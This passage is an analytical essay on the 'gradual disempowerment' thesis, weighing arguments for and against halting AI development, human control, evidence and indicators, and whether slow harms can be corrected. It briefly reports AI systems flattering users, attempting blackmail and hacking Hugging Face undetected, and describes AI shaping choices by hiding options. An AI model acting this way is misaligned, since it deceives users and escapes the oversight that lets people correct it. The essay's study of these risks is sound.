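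Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, argues from history instead. According to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, he argues that people built civilisation and so are entitled to keep running it, even if AI systems join the conversation. He cheerfully calls this "human chauvinism". The reviewer agrees with his conclusion but complains that he doesn't explain what makes human control valuable. The argument from history is also weaker for later generations. The founders of a village have a good claim to run it when newcomers arrive, but few of us would accept that their great-grandchildren may permanently exclude the newcomers' great-grandchildren from running it.

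### The reversal test

*The Reversal Test* (2006), by the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, proposes a way to detect status-quo bias. It cites an experiment in which researchers gave one group of students a mug and another group a chocolate bar, then let everyone swap. About 90 per cent kept what they had. If the first gift had made no difference to what the students wanted, about half should have swapped.

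The test applies to anything that can go up or down. We ask people who think that raising it would be bad whether lowering it would also be bad. If they say yes, they believe that today's level is better than the levels on either side. That would be a lucky coincidence, so they should explain why they believe it. If they can't, we should suspect bias. Bostrom and Ord were writing about human enhancement, and their main example was people who oppose raising human intelligence but wouldn't want it to fall either.

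Supporters of the disempowerment thesis think that less human influence would be bad, so we can test whether they simply favour the way things are now by asking if they think more would be good. If "influence" means people's control over institutions, Kulveit and colleagues pass easily, since the democratic reforms they propose would give people more control than they have now.

The answer is less clear if "influence" means the share of decisions that people make instead of machines. Algorithms already recommend products, trade shares and plan deliveries, and few supporters of a halt want people to take all that work back. Supporters seem to think that both more and less delegation would be worse than the current level.

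Their explanation is that people can still switch these algorithms off, and companies and states still need people for most other things, but neither would be true beyond some level of delegation. Similarly, a household can benefit from a mortgage but be ruined by one three times as large. This explanation shows why there should be a limit, but not why the limit should be where we are now. Someone who wants to halt development in 2026 rather than 2030 also has to argue that nobody knows where the danger begins and that it is safer to stop early. That is a case for caution rather than status-quo bias, and it needs evidence about the danger.

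Bostrom and Ord also describe a "double reversal test". Suppose a chemical in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and doctors use a gene therapy to raise it by the same amount. Years later the chemical disappears, so people are about to become cleverer than they ever were. If nobody would want to reverse the therapy then, it would probably have been worth having even without the chemical.

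We can imagine the same sequence with influence. A country gives every citizen a trustworthy AI delegate to make up for the influence they lose as companies automate. Then automation stalls, leaving citizens with more influence than they had before it started. Hardly anyone would want to take the delegates away. The delegates and other reforms that strengthen people's control are therefore worth having whether or not AI is a threat. A halt would remove the threat but leave people's influence at its present level, so anyone who passes the first test by saying that more influence would be good should want more than a halt.

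Critics of a halt can fail the test too. The status quo can be a trend as well as a fixed state, and AI development is now the trend. If a world had stopped developing AI in 2015 and got used to it, Barnett would presumably campaign to start again, even if people would lose influence as a result. Someone who would leave that halt in place but opposes one in our world may simply prefer whatever is already happening. They could reply that changing course is disruptive, but supporters of the disempowerment thesis can use the same defence.

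The same goes for the speed of development. Anyone who says slower progress would be bad should also say whether faster progress would be good. If they think the present pace is about right, they have to explain why. The pace depends on chip supply, investors' money and rivalry between companies, none of which is likely to produce the best speed for humanity.

### Would it be a mistake to keep control?

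Davidson objects that the paper treats handing decisions to AI as bad in itself. He writes that people are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that truly aligned AI could be better than us in every respect. It could also increase our effective control, because we would more often get the results we wanted. Refusing a handoff to such AI could therefore be "a grave mistake". He compares people in that world to a ten-year-old making big decisions. He wouldn't hand over control to just any AI, but he thinks it would be very bad to stop AI from replacing people once there is strong evidence that it is deeply aligned.

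Some handoffs clearly fit his description. If an AI system can close a city's flood barriers within seconds, a council that insists on voting first will have less control over flooding than one that lets the system act. But the council has already decided to keep the water out. It doesn't follow that the AI should decide whether the city spends its money on flood barriers or schools.

One *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author replied that Davidson should say whom the AI is aligned to. If a government's AI systems are faithful to the state as an institution, officials will merely approve what the systems decide, and no person will have real power. If the systems are faithful to the president, the republic becomes a personal dictatorship. Davidson asked why officials would not foresee this and change the AI's goals, and why an AI faithful to the state would not pursue the state's formal goals,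 such as protecting its people. It may well pursue them, but people who are well protected but have no say are still relatively disempowered. Davidson seems to mind this much less than his opponents do. He judges decisions by whether they are good for people or are what people would have wanted.

### The dispute in the AI industry

Handoff became a public controversy in late 2026. On 22 October, Ball gave a lecture at Harvard attacking what he calls the "silent consensus", the belief that AI will inevitably replace people as the main force in society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that it is a consensus because people think this change is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

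*The Silent Consensus*, an OpenAI essay based on the lecture, gives only Ball's own views. In it, he imagines a company whose AI systems do its research, negotiate its contracts, invest its money and make its products, all better than rivals that combine people with AI. If people only slow the company down, its managers and owners have a strong incentive to stop running it themselves. Hammer Co. faced the same pressure over its workers, but in Ball's example the pressure extends to the people in charge.

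Ball doesn't accept that this is bound to happen. He told the Harvard audience that if believers in the silent consensus had heard five or ten years ago what AI can do today, they would have predicted far more unemployment and disempowerment than there is. He admitted that he might be wrong, and that many basic principles of liberalism may have to go if autonomous AI companies start to outcompete human ones.

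A month later, the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. The reasoning Mills described resembles Davidson's: once AI demonstrably prevents disasters or cures diseases better than anyone, keeping human control becomes irrational or even unethical, just as it would be to keep driving once self-driving cars are safer. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that Amodei had often argued publicly for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

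Several industry leaders have rejected the idea. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should be comfortable with a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces much of his answer. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He argued that even if they were right, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency, and that this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI".

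This is a good reply to Davidson's comparison with a ten-year-old. If greater competence were enough to justify a transfer of power, we should already be taking votes from badly informed citizens and giving them to experts. Davidson could answer that human autocrats serve themselves, while an aligned AI would not. That difference matters, because much of the ordinary case against autocracy is about rulers who abuse their power. But Amodei's argument is meant to hold even if the ruler decides well, so the two disagree about whether self-government is valuable for its own sake.

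Amodei separates governance from tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, where he thinks more autonomy for AI is often desirable. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that Amodei also said it may make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI, to limit job disruption or to keep AI from building its successors too autonomously. The distinction between governance and tasks is sensible, but it gives limited protection against gradual disempowerment, because people can lose control of government without anyone handing it over. Officials can delegate the research for a law, then the drafting, then the decisions about individual cases, and each step will look like automating a task.

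OpenAI's official position, set out in *People must remain in control of the future*, goes further than Amodei's by proposing limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The limits would apply even to a perfectly aligned system, because people may be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding. They could loosen as safeguards improve and people become more capable. The company says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its own future. This comes close to accepting premise 3, but OpenAI denies that a halt follows and describes human empowerment as a reason to keep building AI.

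These statements are poor evidence of what the companies would do under pressure. Mills reports that some AI leaders worry privately that talk of a handover will feed a public backlash, and Anthropic had listed its shares only a week before Amodei's reply. Amodei accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Constantin (2026) reported in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’ to AI* that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him. Still, the dispute shows that people who oppose a halt can value human control as highly as people who support one. Their agreement on this doesn't rule out status-quo bias, since most of the students with mugs also agreed with one another.

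### Bias or value judgement?

In *These Parchment Barriers*, Dean Ball writes that no amount of discovery or economic growth would be worth the loss of individual autonomy in the long run. A critic who cares mainly about comfort or total happiness will disagree. But Ball's view is a judgement about what matters rather than a bias towards the present, because it would also favour giving people more autonomy than they have now.

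The judgement could still be a habit of people who are used to governing themselves. The best evidence against this is that people who have never had self-government often want it badly. Many have risked prison or death to get it, and they were not defending the status quo.

None of the three charges shows that premise 3 depends on bias. Barnett's is the hardest to answer because it ends in a disagreement about values, which no test for bias can settle. If AI systems can flourish, and if possible lives count as much as existing ones, a future in which people matter less might be better overall. Someone who holds that view can reject premise 3 without being mistaken about how AI will affect institutions.

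Supporters of a halt can reply that if people keep control now, they can still share it later, once they know whether AI systems have feelings and can be trusted, but if they give it away, they may be unable to take it back. Someone who thinks the present world is terrible could still want to keep that choice open.

However, this reply supports only a halt that can end. A permanent ban on superintelligence, such as the one in the bill Casar and Sanders introduced, would rule out sharing control even with AI systems that turned out to deserve it. Supporters of a permanent ban therefore need to explain why human control should last for ever, and Ball's argument from history does not give them a reason.

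## Could any evidence show the argument to be wrong?

People can disagree about whether losing influence would be bad without disagreeing about any fact. But premises 1, 2 and 4 are predictions that AI will displace people, that displaced people will lose influence, and that they won't get it back in time, so evidence ought to bear on them. Some critics say it doesn't, because supporters of the gradual disempowerment thesis could interpret any outcome as consistent with it. This is an objection to the thesis, but it also matters for a halt because, if they are right, governments would be giving up a great deal on the basis of a claim nobody could check.

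### When good news and bad news both fit

The thesis is consistent with rising wages, elections held on time and most people saying they are satisfied. Kulveit and colleagues write that growth and apparent prosperity would probably accompany relative disempowerment, "potentially masking the underlying shift in economic power". *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a future in which elections still occur, but representatives merely ratify what algorithms recommend.

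If politics becomes angrier and people trust institutions less, that also fits the argument. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that social media algorithms have already had these effects, and concludes that cultural disempowerment "is not a speculative future".

An observation supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false, so its absence must count against the claim, at least slightly. If angry politics supports the gradual disempowerment thesis, a decade of calmer politics and growing trust would have to weaken it. Anyone who would say the calm was masking disempowerment can't also count the anger as confirmation.

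The social media example is weak evidence. The algorithms did their harm in societies that still depended on people's work, so the harm can't have come from the loss of that dependence. The example supports only the more modest claim that existing systems reward some things that are bad for people.

### Untestable, testable too late, or vague

Critics who call a claim unfalsifiable may mean that it is untestable in principle, that nobody can test it until it is too late, or that it is too vague to test.

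The disempowerment thesis is testable in principle. It would be wrong if AI did nearly all the work for a century while governments kept doing what voters asked. An untestable claim would be that humanity lost control long ago and every sign of control is an illusion, because no possible observation would count against it.

Testing too late is a more serious problem. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines the permanent disempowerment of surviving humans as losing meaningful influence and permanently lacking any realistic means of restoring it. The only evidence of permanence that people could observe would be failed attempts to restore that influence. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people may not notice subtle losses of control until they have ceded authority. No earlier civilisation has handed its work to AI, so there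 are no past cases to learn from, as doctors have with tumours.

The thesis is also vague. Duvenaud told Wiblin that claims such as "humans won't be able to advocate for their own interests" are very hard to make measurable. Researchers would have to define what it means for a group to want something, and work out what would have happened if it had wanted something else. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* represents human agency as a number from 0 to 1, but acknowledges that choosing which forms of influence matter is partly a moral judgement. The number also doesn't show how influence is distributed among people, so a country that a hundred people control completely could get the same score as a democracy.

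Better definitions could remove the vagueness. Researchers would still have no earlier civilisation to study that had gone through the process, but they would find it easier to recognise partial or local versions of it while there is still time to act.

### Does the Mechanize essay apply?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the best-known version of the unfalsifiability charge in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, but they do not discuss gradual disempowerment. They criticise Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI trained by present methods would develop alien aims and kill everyone once it was powerful enough. The three critics founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have a stake in the debate.

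Some critics call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions about future superintelligence but none about earlier systems. The disempowerment thesis is easier to test because it describes a process with stages, in which firms delegate more to AI, workers' share of income falls, and institutions respond less to people. Researchers can look for each of these changes before the process is complete.

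Barnett and colleagues also object to the suggestion that friendly AI systems may be hiding hostile aims. A coworker who brings cookies to the office could be planning to poison everybody, they write, but this is implausible without specific evidence. Under the disempowerment thesis, prosperity may hide a loss of power even if AI systems have no hidden aims and, like the robots at Hammer Co., do exactly what they appear to do. This claim deserves the same suspicion unless power can be measured separately from prosperity.

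Barnett and colleagues' third complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares fit their theory to events after they happen. The book's online appendix claims that a theory of "alien drives" predicts cases such as ChatGPT flattering users and Claude attempting blackmail. Barnett and colleagues reply that flattery and blackmail are distinctly human. *Memetic Capture* is open to a similar complaint about social media, but *Gradual Disempowerment* has had at least one modest predictive success. In January 2025 it warned that firms expecting automation would invest less in training people. The employment gap for young workers in occupations exposed to AI has since widened, although AI may not be the cause.

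The essay also compares the book to theology, because the book reasons at length about beings that don't exist and explains its concepts through parables. Kulveit and colleagues define their terms more carefully and discuss existing institutions, but they have no measure of the influence they expect people to lose.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues objected to its insistence that only empirical evidence counts. Barnett and colleagues do not keep to that standard themselves. In *Life after work*, they predicted that full automation would leave most people far better off, although nobody has observed full automation. Both sides have to reason from theory about a world in which nobody needs human labour.

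### What the indicators show so far

Besides the indicators already described, such as AI's share of GDP, Kulveit and colleagues want to track how much AI systems spend without supervision, how much popular culture people still create, and how common and deep people's relationships with AI are. They also want to know whether democratic processes still change outcomes. They concede that many societal systems have no external reference point for judging how well they serve people.

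The labour share is the easiest measure to check. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives a preliminary figure for American businesses outside farming. The table lists it with the closest available measures for research, culture and politics. The two figures about Claude come from Anthropic and from a study its staff co-wrote.

| Indicator | Latest reading | What the thesis predicts | What would count against it |
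|---|---|---|---|
| US labour share, businesses outside farming | 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947 | A fall towards zero as AI takes over work | A steady or rising share after AI has taken over much of the work |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude leads | 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February | A continued rise, with staff less and less able to change the direction of the work | A plateau, or a rise during which staff can still redirect the work |
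| Conversations with Claude that could severely distort a user's view of reality | Fewer than 1 in 1,000, according to Sharma and colleagues | A rise as people rely on AI more | A steady or falling rate despite heavier use |
| How far government policy follows average citizens' wishes | No recent figure; the data that Gilens and Page used end in 2002 | A decline in states that depend less on citizens' work | No decline in those states |

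A broader measure of the labour share, workers' pay and benefits as a proportion of all income generated in the United States, also fell to a low of 49.6 per cent in the third quarter. Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy* reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

The decline began long before today's AI, though these readings look like early confirmation. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that the share for non-farm businesses was 66.2 per cent in late 1960. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports that Federal Reserve official Barr dates the decline from 2001. Barr's figure of 52.8 per cent for the second quarter predates a data revision, so the 53.0 per cent in the table does not represent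 a recovery.

According to the Hindustan Times article, economists attribute the long decline in the labour share to cheaper computing, imports, weaker unions and the growth of a few very productive firms. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the economist Gregory Daco thinks recent productivity gains also predate AI. At its average pace of decline since 1960, the labour share would take more than 250 years to reach zero, so the thesis implies a much faster fall than the existing trend.

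The long decline also raises doubt about the paper's starting point. Kulveit and colleagues, who used a different data set, described the American labour share as stable at around 60 per cent for over a century.

Suppose someone gives the thesis a 20 per cent chance of being right. They think the labour share has a 90 per cent chance of falling over the next decade if the thesis is right, and a 60 per cent chance if it is wrong, because the share was already falling. If the share falls, they should raise their estimate only to 27 per cent, but if it doesn't, they should lower it to 6 per cent. With these invented but reasonable numbers, a fall in the labour share would be weak evidence for the thesis, and the absence of a fall would be much stronger evidence against it.

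That test requires AI to spread widely during the decade. If it didn't, supporters could fairly say that the test hadn't started. Supporters and critics would need to agree in advance on how much adoption is enough, so that supporters couldn't keep saying this indefinitely.

### Measuring influence instead of adoption

The figure for research led by Claude measures how much work people delegate, but not whether they lose anything by doing so. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* makes this complaint about many proposed measures. If everyone used AI to write all their code, they would not necessarily be disempowered, and many would be glad to have AI do so much valuable work.

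The post suggests asking people whether they feel disempowered, testing how well they can predict what a system will do, and testing whether people who approve AI decisions are only rubber-stamping them. To run the last test in a benefits office where AI proposes decisions and officials sign them, an auditor could slip in 100 wrongful refusals every year. If officials caught 90 of them one year but only five in a later year, they would no longer be making the decisions, even if the office was giving faster and better service.

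One commenter pointed out that oversight can also fail when an official notices an error but says nothing for fear of legal liability, or when the office takes too long to correct it. The audit would therefore have to check whether the claimants eventually got their money.

RAND's *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* proposes tracking how many people belong to "decisive coalitions", groups whose members can settle a matter if they agree. Suppose a bank has two AI models and a loan officer review each loan, and approves it if at least two say yes. Each reviewer has equal formal power, but if the two models always agree, the officer never affects the result. A count of people involved in decisions wouldn't show this, so researchers would also have to measure how often people change the outcome.

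RAND also recommends that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. A tax office could switch off its AI for a week each year and see whether the staff could still do the work. If offices kept passing this test while delegating more work to AI each year, that would count against premise 4. If they began to fail, people would have a warning before the loss spread everywhere. But passing would not show that a company could stop using AI without falling behind its competitors.

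Researchers can already test premise 2 on groups that became less needed while keeping their votes. In 1972, striking British miners caused power cuts and won a large pay rise. By 1984 the government had stockpiled coal and could burn more oil, and a year-long strike failed. This fits the thesis, although the miners' union was also divided. Pensioners are evidence against it, because they kept their influence after they stopped working. The evidence from oil states is mixed. None of these cases tests the thesis fully, because the state still needed most of its other citizens.

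In another approach, Duvenaud and several colleagues are training language models only on text written before a certain year, such as 1930. They can then test how well a forecasting method predicts the headlines of 1940, improve it, and use it with a current model to predict the 2030s. This could show which forecasting methods deserve trust. However, the historical data contain no period in which an economy could do without people, so a method that works well for 1940 might still fail to predict what happens when one can.

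Disempowerment still has no standard measure. Duvenaud told Wiblin in August 2025 that his co-author Deger Turan, who heads the forecasting platform Metaculus, was helping to create a Gradual Disempowerment Index. In July 2026, Metaculus listed three indexes, on the spread of AI, readiness for AGI by 2030 and threats to American democracy, but not the disempowerment index.

### The published probabilities

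Kulveit and colleagues quote a specific forecast that the AI researcher Andrew Critch made in 2024. He gave a 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually cede control of the earth to AGI in a way that led to extinction. He put 40 of those 50 percentage points between 2030 and 2040, and expected the last people to die between 2040 and 2050.

This forecast can be tested. If people were still in control after 2040, Critch would have to drop 40 of the 50 percentage points he gives to catastrophe. If the other ten all concern later years, and the remaining 50 are for futures without any catastrophe, his estimate should fall to about 17 per cent (10 out of 60). He also expects industries to automate until together they could sustain an economy without people. Others can check that claim earlier by asking how long mines, power stations and chip factories could run if nobody came to work.

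Duvenaud gives a 70 to 80 per cent chance of "doom" by 2100. He means a world in which almost everything he values has been destroyed, whether by a sudden takeover or by gradual disempowerment. But he told Wiblin that his figure would be only 5 to 10 per cent if he thought a future of flourishing competition among non-human beings was good. He expects the same events in both cases. Most of the higher figure therefore depends on his values, and evidence about AI could not show which figure is right.

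In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson guesses only a relative likelihood: that the disempowerment of all humans despite well-aligned AI is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. If the chance of either of those were 30 per cent, the chance of disempowerment would be about 3 per cent. That figure can't be compared directly with Critch's 50 per cent, because Critch doesn't assume that the AI is well aligned.

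Forecasters can also predict narrower events. The Metaculus question *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* had a community forecast of 7.9 per cent in January 2025, but only 16 people had contributed, so the figure means little. Still, forecasts with a deadline can be checked against what happens, which is difficult to do with most of the literature on disempowerment.

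These numbers are individual judgements, not the output of a tested model. Their spread shows that thoughtful people who know the argument well can draw very different conclusions from it.

### Are the critics any easier to refute?

Many critics, including Davidson, predict that people will adapt as problems emerge. This prediction has no deadline either. If unemployment rose for ten years, they could still say that people would adapt, just as supporters of the thesis can say that prosperity is hiding the damage.

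The opposing prediction, that people will regain lost influence, also can't be clearly refuted until they have permanently failed to regain it, and by then the catastrophe has happened. Critics therefore can't treat the lack of a decisive early test as a fault of the disempowerment thesis alone.

Some of their narrower claims could be tested sooner. The Hindustan Times article quotes Jason Draho of the bank UBS, who expects politics to "push back" if workers' share of income keeps falling sharply, which would limit how far the share can fall. His prediction would be useful if he said where the limit was. A critic might say, for example, that the broader measure won't stay below 45 per cent for more than five years. If it did, the critic would have to admit that politics had not pushed back in time.

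Optimists who expect augmentation could similarly commit to a prediction that junior hiring will recover by a certain year. Ball has already used this kind of test against the other side, when he argued that believers in the "silent consensus" would have predicted far more unemployment by now. His point would be stronger if he had cited predictions they actually made.

### How much testing should a halt require?

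Governments sometimes have to act on claims that nobody can safely test, such as the claim that a large nuclear war would cause a global famine. Their decisions should depend on how likely the harm is, how bad it would be and what society would give up to prevent it. A 5 per cent chance of extinction could justify drastic action even without decisive evidence.

However, people should rarely be very confident in a claim they can't test. A supporter of a halt who thinks disempowerment has a 10 per cent chance can appeal to the size of the stakes, but one who puts the chance at 90 per cent also has to explain how they can know so much about a situation that has never occurred.

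Vagueness is a bigger problem for a halt than for more modest policies. Publishing better statistics or auditing a benefits office would be worthwhile even if the thesis turned out to be wrong. A halt needs a start date and a condition for ending. If rising wages and working elections can't reassure anyone, it is hard to see what would allow governments to lift the halt. Under pacing, development resumes when companies show that a model is safe. Supporters of a halt on disempowerment grounds need a comparable condition, such as several years of successful audits and shutdown tests in government and major industries.

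Governments could instead agree now to halt development if certain measures got worse. Wages would be a poor trigger, since they might keep rising until shortly before they collapsed. A better trigger would be officials failing to catch planted errors, because this could show up while people were still prosperous. But companies would have a reason to train staff to pass the audits, and governments that profited from AI might dispute the results or change the threshold. A conditional halt would also need the same international enforcement as an immediate one, and countries would have to build it before they knew whether they would use it.

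A halt would allow a good test of premise 2. Companies would keep adopting existing models, so researchers could watch for years how institutions treated people whose work they needed less, without more capable models arriving in the meantime. Researchers would learn less about premise 1, because they couldn't find out whether better models would have displaced people from most of their roles.

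## Could slow harms be corrected as they appear, without a halt?

Some critics argue that a harm that builds up over decades leaves time to correct it. They dispute premise 4, the claim that people could not reverse their loss of influence in time, so their objection counts against both the gradual disempowerment thesis and a halt.

The dispute is about correctability, the chance that people notice a harmful drift, agree that something should change, act, and undo the harm while they still can. Smoking shows that people can correct a slow harm without a dramatic incident. In 1950, researchers in Britain and the United States showed that smokers were far more likely to get lung cancer, and by the mid-1960s both governments had accepted this finding. Britain raised cigarette taxes, banned cigarette advertising and, by 2007, banned smoking in pubs and workplaces. The share of British adults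 who smoke fell from almost half in the early 1970s to about one in ten.

Tobacco companies resisted throughout the process, which took more than half a century. But smoking never made citizens less useful to the state. The loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe would weaken the people who have to correct it, and could do so at each of the four steps.

### The case for waiting

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson asks whether people could respond to these problems as they emerge. If an AI system or a group of plotters tried to seize power, people might see the danger too late, and they would face a powerful opponent. Gradual disempowerment would instead give them years to study what was happening, and they could use powerful AI to help. If it threatened everyone's survival, everyone would have an enormous incentive to solve it. Davidson concludes that researchers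 should put off most work on the problem. He doesn't discuss a halt, but if most research can wait, a halt presumably can too.

He also doubts that slightly flawed AI systems, which serve people badly but don't try to take over, would stay flawed for long. He argues that companies could have millions of AI researchers, each thinking more than 100 times faster than a person, work on the flaws. This is a reasonable point about flawed systems, but it doesn't apply to the robots at Hammer Co., which have no flaw to fix.

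The case for correcting slow harms as they appear is weakest on incentives. When AI has replaced a fifth of a country's workers, the rest can still strike. When it has replaced nearly all of them, many more people will want change, but far fewer will be able to force it by striking. Waiting is safe only if people act while they still have leverage, and many of them may see little reason to act then because they will be enjoying cheaper goods and better services.

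People may also have less time to correct slow harms than "gradual" suggests. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz reports one reader's summary that put the process at perhaps five to ten years. He distinguishes human extinction from an earlier point of no return, after which people have no realistic way to recover. He quotes a researcher known as Davidad, who put extinction 10 to 20 years away but an irrecoverable loss of control only one to five. Mowshowitz thinks it's possible that this point passed when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model for anyone to download. These are guesses by people who were already worried, but if a point of no return exists, it could well come before the harm is obvious.

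### Noticing a loss that feels like a convenience

Benjamin Boudreaux, who worked on RAND's model of human agency, expects no clear moment at which people lose control. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, he says the change might feel like a relief, because decisions would seem to be getting easier. He is especially concerned about what he calls agenda control, in which AI makes no decisions but determines which options people see. Suppose a city council asks an AI system for three possible routes for a new road, then debates and votes freely. If the system leaves out a fourth route that would have spared a neighbourhood, the councillors can reject the route the AI recommends and still not know the fourth existed.

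Dean Ball describes a different obstacle in his Harvard lecture, *The Silent Consensus*. He gave it during what some people were calling "Black October", when frontier AI systems had found serious security flaws in the internet's basic infrastructure. He expects another urgent problem like this every month. Officials could handle each one wisely and still end up with a future they would have rejected, because nobody had time to think about the general direction.

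Even specialists can miss a change in systems they run. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* describes how OpenAI spent months training models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board. The company found out only after its agents had hacked Hugging Face. A slow shift of decisions across thousands of offices would be harder to spot, because no single organisation would be watching them all. Better statistics and audits would help, and AI could do much of the tedious checking if someone decided to have it done.

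### Would people put up with it?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, examines *Gradual Disempowerment* and a scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which many smaller harms from AI build up until society collapses. He thinks such a quiet slide is implausible. Both scenarios, he finds, include only feedback loops that make matters worse, like the one between corporate wealth and political influence. He argues that real societies also produce corrective feedback, as people see what is happening to them and push back, and that leaving this out reduces people to "relatively static onlookers".

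He traces the omission to technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow. He prefers a historian's comparison of an invention to an open door, which people still have to decide to walk through. Their decision depends on what they believe. A false rumour that a bank is failing can ruin it, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, if the public blames AI for dismissals caused by a company's own bad decisions, those dismissals can still build support for a movement against AI.

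Such movements have formed before. The Luddites broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and English farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička sees early signs of a similar movement in hunger strikes against AI companies, attempts to sabotage models by corrupting their training data, and the American screenwriters' demands for rules on AI. The people at risk now include many skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than weavers were. He also expects an opposing movement of people whose jobs and businesses depend on AI. Some people will grow fond of AI companions or carers, and they could join it too. Others will feel that the same systems are telling them how to live, and rebel.

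Jedlička also objects that Kulveit and colleagues predict "global and permanent" disempowerment but treat the world as one place in their scenarios. The European Union has a long tradition of protecting workers, the Chinese Communist Party controls its economy tightly, and the United States has relied largely on voluntary rules. Early choices can also fix a country's path for a long time. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute between railway companies over track width, and railways still use the width it set. If countries take different paths with AI, some may keep people in charge and give others an example to copy. This helps only if the careful countries can compete with the rest, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

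Jedlička's term "social singularity" describes a society that changes abruptly because people expect transformative AI, before it has arrived. Their reaction could redirect or stop the technology, so predicting disempowerment might prevent it. The campaign for a halt seems to be an example of such a reaction. Someone who uses Jedlička's argument to oppose a halt would be relying on public resistance while rejecting one of the things resisters want.

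Jedlička's criticism of Kulveit and colleagues is partly fair. They do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to shape policy and opinion. But they say little about how people would fight back, and Jedlička is right that this makes their story too smooth. His examples show that people resist, but they don't show that resistance succeeds. The Luddites lost. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812 and sent thousands of troops against them, when the state still needed men to serve as soldiers. The screenwriters did better, but they went on strike while studios still needed their scripts.

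Jedlička doesn't claim that things will turn out well, either. He thinks that conflict over AI could become violent, within countries or between them. An uprising might stop AI, or a government might crush it and entrench the existing order for decades. He warns of survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a danger only by those who came through it. Societies have often escaped technological traps, but they have never faced systems that think better than people do. He can also imagine events following the gradual scenario for a long time until unrest suddenly erupts. He gives no probabilities for any of this. If his argument is right, silent submission is less likely but civil conflict is possible, which gives both sides a reason to want peaceful correction early.

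### From anger to agreement

Widespread anger doesn't produce agreement on a remedy. Davidson thinks agreement among the powerful would be fairly easy, because only a few states and companies lead in AI. They deal with one another repeatedly, so each can punish a rival that breaks a promise, and governments can regulate the companies.

Davidson also works out how this could fail. Hundreds of officials, executives and owners might have to agree, and many would adopt ideologies that deny anything is being lost. Some would refuse even a good deal with people they hate. Treaties could also be hard to verify. If the United States and China wanted AI systems to guarantee one, the American system would need to inspect the Chinese system's code and training data to check that it would comply. China would refuse, fearing that the inspector would pass its secrets to Washington, and the United States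 would refuse a Chinese inspector for the same reason. Davidson considers this scenario coherent but unlikely on the scale he imagines.

AI could also influence what people want to agree on. In the discussion of Davidson's notes, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* claimed that anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan often influence right-wing debate in the United States and affect what Elon Musk thinks, although he is more than ten million times richer than they are. AI systems with no money might have a similar effect. Another commenter was more hopeful, arguing that if AI makes it cheap to produce material that is about as engaging as possible, groups that fund only 1 per cent of it could compete with the other 99 per cent, and people may simply prefer a message that favours people.

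Political institutions also move slowly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. Britain took decades to ban smoking in pubs after accepting that cigarettes cause cancer, and five to ten years would not be enough for a process that slow.

### Narrower measures than a halt

Critics of a halt usually prefer measures aimed directly at the harm. Governments could tax AI revenue and share the proceeds, or reserve certain decisions for people. Margaret Mitchell told CBS News that developers and employers could add "strategic friction", meaning planned steps where a person has to do some of the work. A hospital might make doctors write down their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. This would take a few minutes per patient, but it would catch some mistakes and keep the doctors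 in practice.

Mowshowitz likes the tax but wonders how it would work once AI directs most of what people do. A consultancy could pay someone to sign AI-written reports, then declare the fees as human earnings. He expects required human oversight to become a formality, because overseers will know that the AI decides better than they do and that they may lose their jobs if they slow it down. Social norms against relying on AI restrain only people, and those who follow them fall behind those who don't.

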